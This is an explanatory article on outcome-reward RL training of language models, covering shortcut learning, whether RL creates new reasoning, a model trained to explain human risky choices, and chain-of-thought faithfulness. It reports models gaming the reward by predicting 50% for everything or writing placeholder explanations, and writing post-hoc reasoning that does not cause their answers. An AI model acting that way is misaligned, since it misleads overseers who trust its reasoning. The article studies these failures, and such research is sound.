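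In the third row, the model has learned a shortcut, a feature or habit that yields correct predictions without the reasoning the task is meant to require. For example, nearly all the false claims in a fact-checking dataset might contain the word "never". The explanation "this claim is too sweeping to be true" could then predict the verdict better than an honest attempt to weigh the evidence. Rewards vary little when 93% of answers are correct, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation enlarges the small penalty on sound explanations to −0.12.

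Partial credit weakens the protection that a large answer space gives against guessing, so a numerical prediction may not belong in the first row even though a percentage can take a hundred values. If the reward is one minus the error and 71% of people choose the gamble, a model that writes 50 without any reasoning still gets a reward of 0.79.

Pang and Wang's experiments with string puzzles give some support for this argument. They got their model to derive more and guess less in three ways. They added puzzles with a single solution, cut the maximum output from 8,000 tokens to 5,000, which left less room for trial and error, and forbade certain digits in the solutions, which ruled out many guesses. However, the training mixture that produced the most derivation wasn't the most accurate, because the model made more mistakes carrying out the derivations.

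### How well the premise holds

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem on mathematics, using a measure based on pass@K. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled outputs has the correct answer, and their version counts an output only if its explanation is also sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, to a version trained on mathematics problems using an outcome reward. A smaller language model judged each explanation three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

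The trained model scored higher at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The difference was small on two easier collections, and there was no improvement on a third collection, which includes many physics problems and less standardized answers. In a training run done for the paper, the share of sound explanations among correct answers began to rise within the first few steps and kept rising.

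These results support the theorem's conclusion more directly than its premise, because the share of sound explanations among correct answers doesn't measure how often unsound ones lead to correct answers. One of their observations suggests that the premise can stop holding. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its explanations were still flawed. On those questions, flawed explanations must also have led to correct answers almost every time, so the gap between α and β had almost closed and the reward could do little more to improve the reasoning.

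Mathematics is also a favourable case, because an accurate and complete proof determines the answer, so α is close to 1 almost by definition. By contrast, a true explanation of why people like a gamble may be consistent with predicting that anywhere between 60% and 80% of them will like it.

Even in mathematics, where the answer space is large, a model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. One AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square, then wrongly placed the crossing point on the curve, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On a problem about a tetrahedron, it used a wrong formula, filled in a matrix with wrong values and gave the correct answer, 104, without finishing the calculation. Both problems date from 2024, so the model may have seen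 the answers during pretraining, and a model that remembers an answer can give it after almost any explanation.

The premise also compares averages, which can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose again that 40% of explanations are sound and succeed 90% of the time. Another 10% use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time, and the remaining 50% succeed only 2% of the time. Unsound explanations then succeed 17.5% of the time on average, far less often than sound ones, so the premise holds. But the shortcut has an advantage of +0.49, compared with +0.44 for sound explanations. Once training has eliminated the explanations that rarely succeed, the shortcut is the only unsound kind left. The premise is then false, and sound explanations start to become less common.

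Wen and colleagues expect the opposite trend, with α rising and β falling as the model learns. But training also improves the predictions that follow unsound explanations, which raises β. Wen and colleagues accept that their premise can fail, because a mistaken habit from pretraining may happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce it. They suggest human feedback as one remedy.

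### When a correct step earns no advantage

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) applies a similar condition to every step of an explanation. It treats reasoning as a series of steps in which the model picks one skill from a fixed set to produce the next token. Training changes only how often the model picks each skill. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives some support for this simplification, reporting that a linear approximation around the pretrained model often describes the trained model well, with little change in its internal features.

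The key quantity is the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | the model picks this skill at this step) / P(success | it picks a different one)

Barzilai and colleagues prove that the expected change in the skill's logit is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ. Training therefore makes the skill more common if ρ is above 1 and less common if ρ is below 1, whether or not the skill is the correct one. If we treat a whole explanation as a single step, ρ for sound explanations is 45, 1.8 and 0.95 in the three tasks in the table above.

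Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct skill has a ratio above 1 by some fixed margin and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and if this stays true as the model improves. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is manageable even for long explanations.

But the margin can be extremely small. In their example, the model reads a string of +1s and −1s and must multiply a hidden selection of them, deciding at each position whether to include the number. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so a nearly correct selection does no better than a random one. A correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1/2^(d−1) for a string of length d. With 20 numbers it is about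 one in 524,000, and training would take impractically long.

Partly correct reasoning is more useful in many ordinary problems. Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by 0.5. The correct skill then has a ratio of 2 at every step, however long the explanation is. Barzilai and colleagues think this is closer to how language models work, because models can often recover from a mistake. But the better a model is at recovering, the less training discourages wrong steps. If it recovers 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.11.

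The last example shows how the outcome can depend on the model's initial probabilities. The question is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing "1, 1" always succeeds, writing "2, 2" succeeds only if the question was 1, and mixed pairs always fail. Let p₀ be the probability that the model initially writes 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, with probability p₀. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The ratio of the first success probability to the second is 2p₀/(1 − p₀), which is above 1 only if p₀ is above one third.

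A model that starts at 40% succeeds 40% of the time after a 1 and 30% after a 2, so training moves it towards "1, 1" and perfect accuracy. A model that starts at 30% succeeds 30% of the time after a 1 and 35% after a 2, so training moves it towards "2, 2", where it stays at 50% accuracy, even though both models have the same skills. The theorems and simulations cover only this simplified setting, but something similar could happen when a real language model writes explanations. A model that correctly calculates the average payoff of a gamble but cannot work out how people weigh it against risk may predict better by writing only "people avoid risk".

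### Does training create new explanations?

If the result depends so much on the starting model, training may only bring out reasoning that the model could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it does. They compared pretrained models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on one try, but the pretrained models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on, the figures were:

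| GRPO training steps | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the pretrained model had also solved. For two problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the pretrained model was to write the trained model's explanations, and found that they resembled the ones it was already likely to write. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations solved more problems than its pretrained version, however many tries both were given.

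They think that pretraining both makes the method possible and limits it. There are so many possible texts that a model that hadn't been pretrained would almost never produce a correct answer. But nearly everything a pretrained model tries resembles what it would have written anyway, and the exceptions are mostly nonsense that earns no reward.

One objection is that a model given many tries can get some answers right by luck. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore required a sound explanation as well, and the pretrained model's advantage on AIME disappeared. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the explanations for problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model gave at least one sound explanation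 for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it did so for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that the decline occurs but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise this chance, but it concentrates the model on fewer ways of solving problems, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. They found that some problems the pretrained model failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training,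 while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, the model solved more problems on difficult tests in 256 tries than the pretrained model did.

Standard GRPO can't learn from a problem while every output in the group fails, because the rewards are all equal. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write explanations for 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model being trained could solve. They fine-tuned the weaker model on these explanations, then trained it with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 9.8 points, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The result supports Yue and colleagues' view of plain outcome rewards, and suggests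 that a little outside help can overcome the limit.

Problem difficulty and training length seem to explain some of the disagreement. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that hard problems add little to overall accuracy during training but do the most to expand the range of problems a model can solve, and that prolonged training on easy problems can shrink that range. Yao and colleagues' two-stage account also implies that both sides are partly right. They tested a version of GRPO that learns only from below-average outputs and found that it improved accuracy while keeping most of the pretrained model's variety.

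*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what training changes inside the explanation. It let a pretrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens, yet raised accuracy on one try from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the pretrained model favour its own most probable solutions more strongly gave no such gain. Training had therefore taught some decisions that the pretrained model wouldn't normally make, although the pretrained model could carry out the rest of the solution itself.

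One of those decisions was to begin with the word "Alright". Forcing the pretrained model to start this way produced 35% of the improvement by itself. The word is neither true nor false, so this part of the gain came from prompting the model into a better way of working, not from any new reason. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, in arithmetic, training changed what models wrote without reshaping their internal representations of reasoning errors.

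Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no explanation is impossible for it. But if it solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it will still fail 256 tries in a row 77% of the time. Training that raises the success rate to one in ten could count as creating an ability or as bringing out one the model already had. The experiments by Yue, Wen, Chen, Cai, Zhang and their colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what much larger training runs can do.

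The two positions have different implications for explanations that no one has thought of. If Yue and colleagues are right, an outcome reward can uncover an unknown regularity in how people choose between gambles only if the pretrained model already proposes it occasionally. The model can still propose unpublished ideas by combining familiar ones. But developers would have to look for new explanations by improving pretraining, sampling far more widely or adding ideas from elsewhere, because longer training on the reward would mostly make the model repeat the explanations it already produces most often.

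If training can extend what a model is able to do, it could also reach explanations that the model almost never writes at first. Barzilai and colleagues' analysis suggests that a theory with three parts can emerge one part at a time if each part makes predictions a little more accurate. A reward based on the size of the error helps, because some predictions in a group are nearly always closer than others. A theory that improves predictions only once all its parts are in place is more like the hidden selection of numbers, and training is unlikely to find it even if it is true.

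## What happened when a model was trained to explain and predict human choices?

Human choices between gambles are a hard test for an outcome reward, because a vague guess still gets a lot of partial credit and many explanations fit the same percentage. Zhu and colleagues, whose gambles are the examples used so far, wanted a single model that could predict what share of people would choose each option and explain why in plain language. They treat the text the model writes before its prediction as a verbal account of the mental processes behind people's choices.

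One of Zhu and colleagues' points of comparison was Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Its developers fine-tuned it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur often predicts these choices better than the models psychologists built for particular experiments, but it doesn't explain them. Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that could predict choices with similar accuracy and also explain them.

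### The training setup

Zhu and colleagues used choices13k, the largest available collection of human risky choices. They trained on 13,102 problems and held back 1,462 for testing. They prompted their model, the 7-billion-parameter general-purpose assistant Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to act as a psychological theorist and to explain before predicting.

The model wrote 12 outputs for each problem. The main reward was one minus the absolute error, as in the earlier examples, or zero if the two percentages didn't add up to 100. A separate format reward gave 0.25 for including exactly one prediction in the required format, and another 0.25 for putting it after the reasoning. Neither reward scored the content of the explanation. The model reached the full 0.5 format reward within the first few training steps. After that, nearly every output received the same format reward, which cancels out when GRPO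 subtracts the group's average.

Standard GRPO failed. The model came to write one repetitive explanation that computed the average payoff of both options, then predicted 50% for every problem, whatever the averages were. A 50% split was the most common result in the human data, which may have encouraged this. Zhu and colleagues tried other reward formulas and bonuses for varied predictions, but neither helped. They solved the problem by no longer dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. The division had given too much influence to problems on which the rewards barely varied.

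For comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained the same model with two supervised methods. In standard fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the formatted answer, and in the Centaur-style version, it learned only from the tokens that recorded human choices. Both supervised models gave their percentages without an explanation.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

| Training | Output | Mean squared error | Typical error |
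|---|---|---|---|
| None | Explanation, then prediction | .0694 | 26 points |
| Outcome reward | Explanation, then prediction | .0148 | 12 points |
| Standard supervised | Prediction only | .0144 | 12 points |
| Centaur-style supervised | Prediction only | .0155 | 12 points |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.)

The three trained models did not differ significantly on the test problems. The gap between the outcome reward and standard fine-tuning was .0004, plus or minus about .0015, so any real difference is probably small. This margin accounts for variation between problems but not between training runs, and repeating the training could give somewhat different results.

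The model that explained first was thus about as accurate as the models that didn't explain. But the models also differed in how they were trained, so this doesn't show that explaining had no effect. The outcome reward accounts for how far off a number is, which might have helped, while writing an explanation might have hurt. Separating the two effects would require training a model with the same reward but no explanation, and Zhu and colleagues don't report doing so.

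They do report two older results for reference. A specialised neural network that reads the probabilities and payoffs as numbers had an error of .0113. A neural network version of prospect theory had an error of .0204. Prospect theory is a leading psychological theory in which people give losses more weight than equal gains and misjudge probabilities. If these figures are comparable, nearly a quarter of the explaining model's squared error came from patterns in human choice that the specialised network captured and the explaining model missed.

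Generating explanations also took much more computing power. Training took 80 hours on four H100 chips, compared with about five hours on one older A100 for each supervised model. Making predictions took about six times as long.

The outcome reward did much worse than supervised training when Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model's error was .0526 after training with the outcome reward, compared with .0162 and .0163 after the two kinds of supervised training. After outcome-reward training, it rarely computed or compared average payoffs in its explanations, which Zhu and colleagues think is probably why it predicted poorly. They see this as evidence that the reward mostly brings out reasoning the starting model can already do. But Gemma and Qwen differ in more than size, so the comparison can't show how large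 a model needs to be.

### Swapping the explanations

Since explaining didn't improve accuracy, the case for the method depends on the explanations themselves. To find out whether they affected the predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final prediction from each output and gave the remaining text to a different model to complete. The original Qwen model had to predict from the trained model's explanations, and the trained model had to predict from the original's. The table gives the mean squared errors:

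| Source of the explanation | Original model predicts | Trained model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | .0694 | .0695 |
| Trained model | .0212 | .0148 |
| Standard supervised model | .0785 | not reported |
| Centaur-style model | .0728 | not reported |

When the original model used the trained model's explanations, it closed 88% of the gap in error between the two. The trained model did no better than the original when it used the original's explanations. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on the text of the explanations. Training seems to have changed which explanations the model wrote (one part of the gradient) much more than how it turned an explanation into a number (the other part).

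The test doesn't show which part of the text mattered. Zhu and colleagues removed the formatted prediction, but some of the numbered points in the explanations were also final predictions, based on the points before them. If an explanation ended with the statement that about 70% of people would take the gamble, the other model could copy that number without using the reasons.

For the last two rows of the table, Zhu and colleagues asked the supervised models, which had learned to predict without explaining, to reason step by step before answering. Their explanations were no more useful to the original model than its own. The supervised models had learned a lot about human choices, but little of it appeared in their explanations. One reason may be that training them to write only percentages made them worse at writing explanations. Asking an accurate model for its reasons after training was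 not a substitute for training it to explain.

### What the explanations came to cite

The trained model's explanations were usually 500 to 650 tokens long and set out in numbered points. The model typically calculated the average payoff of each option, compared the two, considered psychological biases and attitudes to risk, and arrived at a percentage. The original model already calculated average payoffs and mentioned attitudes to risk. Training seemed to add more references to psychological factors and biases.

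Zhu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, label each point with the psychological concepts it used. These were the most common:

| Concept | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average payoff of an option | 6,495 |
| Risk aversion | Preferring a safer option | 5,210 |
| Loss aversion | Caring more about losses than about equal gains | 1,676 |
| Certainty effect | Giving extra weight to a guaranteed outcome | 1,453 |
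| Risk seeking | Preferring a riskier option | 710 |
| Probability weighting | Treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are | 470 |

Prospect theory, which combines several of these ideas, came up by name only 113 times. Zhu and colleagues suggest that psychologists, who have put much of their effort into cataloguing irrational behaviour, should pay more attention to rational explanations of choice.

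The counts are weak evidence for that suggestion, because they also depend on what the model tended to write before training. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff. For actual human choices, the correlation was only 0.48. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct may also have been a poor starting point, because its developers had already trained it to be an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that this kind of training makes models behave less like people.

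### Training on invented choices

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on choices they had invented, which makes it possible to compare the explanations with the rule that produced the data. In the first of these experiments, all the imaginary people chose the option with the higher average payoff. The explanations soon came to focus on calculating and comparing averages, which matched the rule.

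But risk aversion was still the second most common concept, and herd behaviour and the bandwagon effect were both in the top eight. A formula produced all of these choices, and it included neither risk aversion nor herd behaviour. Zhu and colleagues think risk aversion may have remained because the prompt still asked about people. The model may have referred to herds to explain why everyone chose the same option.

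In a second experiment, the imaginary people preferred whichever option had fewer possible outcomes, regardless of the money. If option A had one possible outcome and option B had two, two thirds of them chose A. The model learned to predict these choices very well, with an average reward approaching 0.97. It also wrote more often about simplicity and complexity, such as by noting that people avoid options with too many uncertainties. Yet aversion to complexity rose only from around 16th to 6th place among the concepts it cited.

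About five concepts unrelated to the data therefore ranked above the only relevant one, even though the predictions were nearly perfect. A psychologist who used the ranking to discover what drove these choices would have got the wrong answer. The rise in the ranking during training did point towards the true rule, so such changes are probably better evidence than the final counts. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the high counts for expected value and risk aversion in the experiment with real choices, because the model already used both concepts before training.

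When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with random percentages, the model predicted 50% for everything and its explanations degenerated, often into gibberish in several languages. Always guessing 50% is the best strategy for such data and earns an average reward of 0.75. No explanation could lead to better predictions than any other, so the rewards probably pushed the wording in random directions. Zhu and colleagues had also set a very low penalty for departing from the original model's wording. In this setup, the explanations seem to have stayed readable only when the data contained something predictable.

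### Ratings of the explanations

Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, each compared ten pairs of explanations from the original and trained models without seeing the predictions. They chose the trained model's explanation as more reasonable 61.5% of the time. With so few volunteers, the plausible range is roughly 51% to 72%, so the preference could be substantial or almost nonexistent. The volunteers also couldn't check whether an explanation was true of the people who had made the choices, so their ratings measure how convincing it was.

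GPT-4.1 rated far more outputs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings rose slightly at first, levelled off after the model's first pass through the training data, and dipped a little towards the end. The model's predictions were most accurate after about 2.6 passes. GPT-4.1 judged the reasoning and the prediction together, so its ratings don't measure the explanations alone. But they suggest that the later gains in accuracy came without any visible improvement in the reasoning.

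### Do the explanations describe how people choose?

An explanation can help predict a choice without describing how anyone made it. Suppose people choose between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $92 and a 90% chance of $25. The model might calculate that the gamble pays $31.70 on average, then adjust its prediction because people dislike risk. A person might never calculate an average, and simply think that a chance at $92 is worth risking $2. The average is still useful to the model as long as people tend to find gambles with higher averages more attractive.

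Using percentages makes this problem worse. If 71% of people take the gamble, perhaps 71% firmly prefer it, or perhaps everyone is undecided and leans slightly towards it. The group might also be a mix of people who calculate, enjoy risk or misread the question. The reward is the same whichever of these the explanation describes.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had already found that a language model could learn to predict such choices by training on arithmetic (*Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*). Their result is weak evidence that people make these choices by doing the same arithmetic.

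Cognitive scientists had a similar argument about Centaur. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, described Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur predicts how a story about someone in an experiment continues, and never takes part in an experiment itself.

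Other critics suspected that Centaur could predict choices without using the experiments' tasks. Two of the researchers who trained the explaining model, Xie and Zhu, found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could outperform specialised models even when they removed the task and left only a person's previous choices. People often repeat or alternate their answers, and Centaur had learned these habits. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a test that gave Centaur instructions to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the original human choices, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested. But it was less accurate than with the correct instructions, so it hadn't ignored the instructions completely.

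Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, give a partial defence. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then replaced the details of the problems and the feedback with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models must have relied on much more than previous choices. Oh and Gobet still don't regard such models as theories of cognition, because the models don't specify any mechanism. They think the models are useful for estimating how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see how much a theory has left to explain.

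The explaining model couldn't use the shortcut that Xie and Zhu found in Centaur, because it was given one problem at a time, without anyone's previous choices. Unlike Centaur, it also proposes mechanisms, although nobody has shown that they are correct.

### Comparing the explanations with people's own reasons

One way to check the proposed mechanisms would be to ask people why they chose as they did. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff had people choose between lotteries and explain their choices in their own words. A language model then identified the reasons in these reports, and those reasons were consistent with the person's choice in 95% of trials. The reasons depended more on the problem than on the person. This is encouraging for a model that writes a new explanation for each problem, and another reason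 to distrust a single ranking of concepts across thousands of problems.

Fuławka and colleagues also found that people's reports revealed more about how they decided than reasons inferred from choices alone. Zhu and colleagues' model had to infer its reasons from choices and whatever psychology was in its pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare its explanations with reasons people gave for the same gambles.

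*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* provides data for comparing a model's explanations with people's own, in the form of 44,038 recordings of people thinking aloud as they made risky choices. A language model that used the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic psychological models and neural networks. Psychologists have long worried that such reports are unreliable, since people may not know why they chose something or may make up a reason. Agreement between a model's explanation and a person's would therefore be useful evidence, but not proof, that either was correct.

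### Turning explanations into theories

Another way to test an explanation is to turn it into a formula. In an example from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, people chose between two products rated by four experts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

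The researchers wrote this rule as a mathematical model, and it fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. On a measure where lower is better, the model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, in which people had gone against the majority and followed a more reliable expert. This suggested that people weigh the majority's view and the experts' reliability together, instead of using reliability only to break ties. A revised formula that combined the two scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person could still understand it.

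In this example, the language model's explanation was only a starting point, and the formula showed where it was wrong. Zhu and colleagues' explanations have not been checked this way. A statement that people dislike risk doesn't specify how much or when, so the model can raise or lower its percentage without contradicting itself.

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, took the opposite approach and built a predictive model, called CORE, out of established psychological ideas. For example, it stores the difference between expected and actual outcomes, and it forgets at a rate that depends on the context. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Binz and Schulz consider accurate prediction necessary but not sufficient, so they also had CORE simulate the participants. It reproduced 50 of 67 known effects, including 9 of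 13 in choices involving risk or delay. Centaur seems to do worse on this kind of test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur struggled to reproduce characteristic patterns of human behaviour when it had to generate choices itself, even on tasks it was trained on.

Binz and Schulz could also remove parts of CORE to see what each part did. With one layer of memory instead of several, for example, it reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects. Nobody has identified a part of Zhu and colleagues' model that corresponds to risk aversion and could be removed in the same way. On the other hand, CORE can't explain in words why most people would take a particular gamble.

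### The authors' position and later work

Zhu and colleagues compare the training to learning to reason like a psychologist. A large pretrained model has already absorbed many theories of human choice, and they think the reward brings out the relevant ones. On this view, the explanations are hypotheses for cognitive scientists to examine. This partly answers the objection that the model is only an observer, since psychologists are observers too. But psychologists run new experiments to find out which hypotheses are wrong, and the training procedure has no equivalent step.

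Zhu and colleagues accept that the method is unlikely to produce an entirely new theory. They doubt that the reward would have led a model to discover prospect theory if it had learned only from text written before the theory existed. The model might still apply ideas from other fields, such as physics or computer science, to human behaviour. They also acknowledge that the older approach, training a predictor first and explaining it afterwards, is slower but sometimes more creative because researchers propose the possible explanations themselves. Large-scale expert ratings would test quality better than ratings by 20 volunteers, but Zhu and colleagues say the resources for this are not available.

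Zhu and colleagues published their work at a major machine learning conference in 2026, and no one appears to have directly replicated it by the end of that year. Oh and Gobet discuss the method as an alternative to Centaur's training but used only supervised fine-tuning. The evidence that an outcome reward can produce useful explanations of human choice therefore comes from one dataset of gambles and one 7-billion-parameter model.

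## Does the trained model rely on the explanation it writes?

When Zhu and colleagues swapped explanations between models, the accuracy of the predictions depended mostly on which model had written the explanation. That suggests their trained model used its own explanations, but an outcome reward doesn't guarantee this, because the model can still see the question and may answer from it alone. Lanham, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that an explanation can come before an answer without causing it.

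### Answers settled in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether they could predict a model's answer before it wrote any explanation. A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations just before the explanation began, once for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and once for "no", and used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to new questions. A simple predictor of this kind is called a probe.

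The tests covered five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a "yes" case above a "no" case, so guessing scores 50%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 99.6% on spotting anachronisms, 99.8% on judging social behaviour and 90.3% on sport, but only 69.0% on logical deduction. On most of these questions, the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to explain.

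Explaining first still raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points on the sports questions and 9.7 on logic across the five models, although the probe predicted the sports answers much better than the logic answers. Even when a model is strongly inclined towards one answer at the start, writing the explanation may change its final answer.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer as it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers pushed throughout the explanation, so the invented fact may have helped change the answer rather than merely justify it.

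In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in an explanation, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods found the answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 explanations by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests the models were working out those answers as they wrote.

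### Two measures of reliance

Lanham and colleagues introduced the truncation test, which cuts an explanation short and makes the model answer from what is left. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of an explanation as after all six, the last five probably didn't affect the answer. Yu and colleagues turned this test into a measure of causal importance that uses probabilities, so it also detects shifts too small to change the answer.

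Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer when it has only the first k of the explanation's T tokens. Causal importance is the average distance between p_k and the probability after the full explanation, p_T:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for Causal Importance of Reasoning, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single probability it equals

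JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when p and q are equal. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches its maximum of 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models both answer "70" to the earlier choice between a certain $27 and a gamble. To keep the sums short, we cut the explanation after each sentence instead of each token:

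| Explanation up to and including | First model's probability of "70" | Distance from 80% | Second model's probability of "70" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let us compare the options." | 10% | 0.397 | 80% |
| "B averages $31.70." | 30% | 0.191 | 80% |
| "The usual loss is only $2." | 60% | 0.035 | 80% |
| "So most people will take B." | 80% | 0 | 80% |

The first model's causal importance is the average of the four distances, or 0.16. The second model's is zero, although it wrote the same explanation and gave the same answer.

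For sufficiency, let x be the question, z′ the explanation without any statement of the answer, and ŷ the answer that a second model, called the verifier, gives with or without the question:

SR = 1 if ŷ(x, z′) = ŷ(z′), and 0 otherwise

SR stands for Sufficiency of Reasoning, and a task's score is the average over many questions. Suppose the explanation is that half of people take a gamble with the same average payoff as the certain option, that each extra dollar adds four points, and that B averages $4.70 more. The verifier can compute 50 + 4 × 4.70 = 68.8 without seeing the question, so the explanation is sufficient even though the rule is invented.

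Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because an explanation can pass without including every step, so a low score is more informative than a high one. The choice of verifier made little difference: scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97.

### Forty kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B before and after GRPO training on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and rotating grids of numbers. The model trained on 20,000 examples per task, received a reward based on its answer, and could write up to 1,024 tokens of explanation.

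Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the explanation short hardly affected the answer there. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them, especially for sufficiency, where the correlation between initial and final scores was 0.62. The results show that higher accuracy is poor evidence that the model has come to rely on its explanations. Since each score held steady or rose on about half the tasks, the results don't establish that an outcome reward generally makes explanations less important.

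Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point line is probably not a sharp threshold. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

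The low-scoring explanations were often only plans. For a small sudoku, the model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and block contained every digit once, then gave its answer without writing out any deductions. On another number puzzle, Llama3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's template. This would be expected from the gradient, because the reward does nothing to preserve useful explanations once the answer no longer depends on them.

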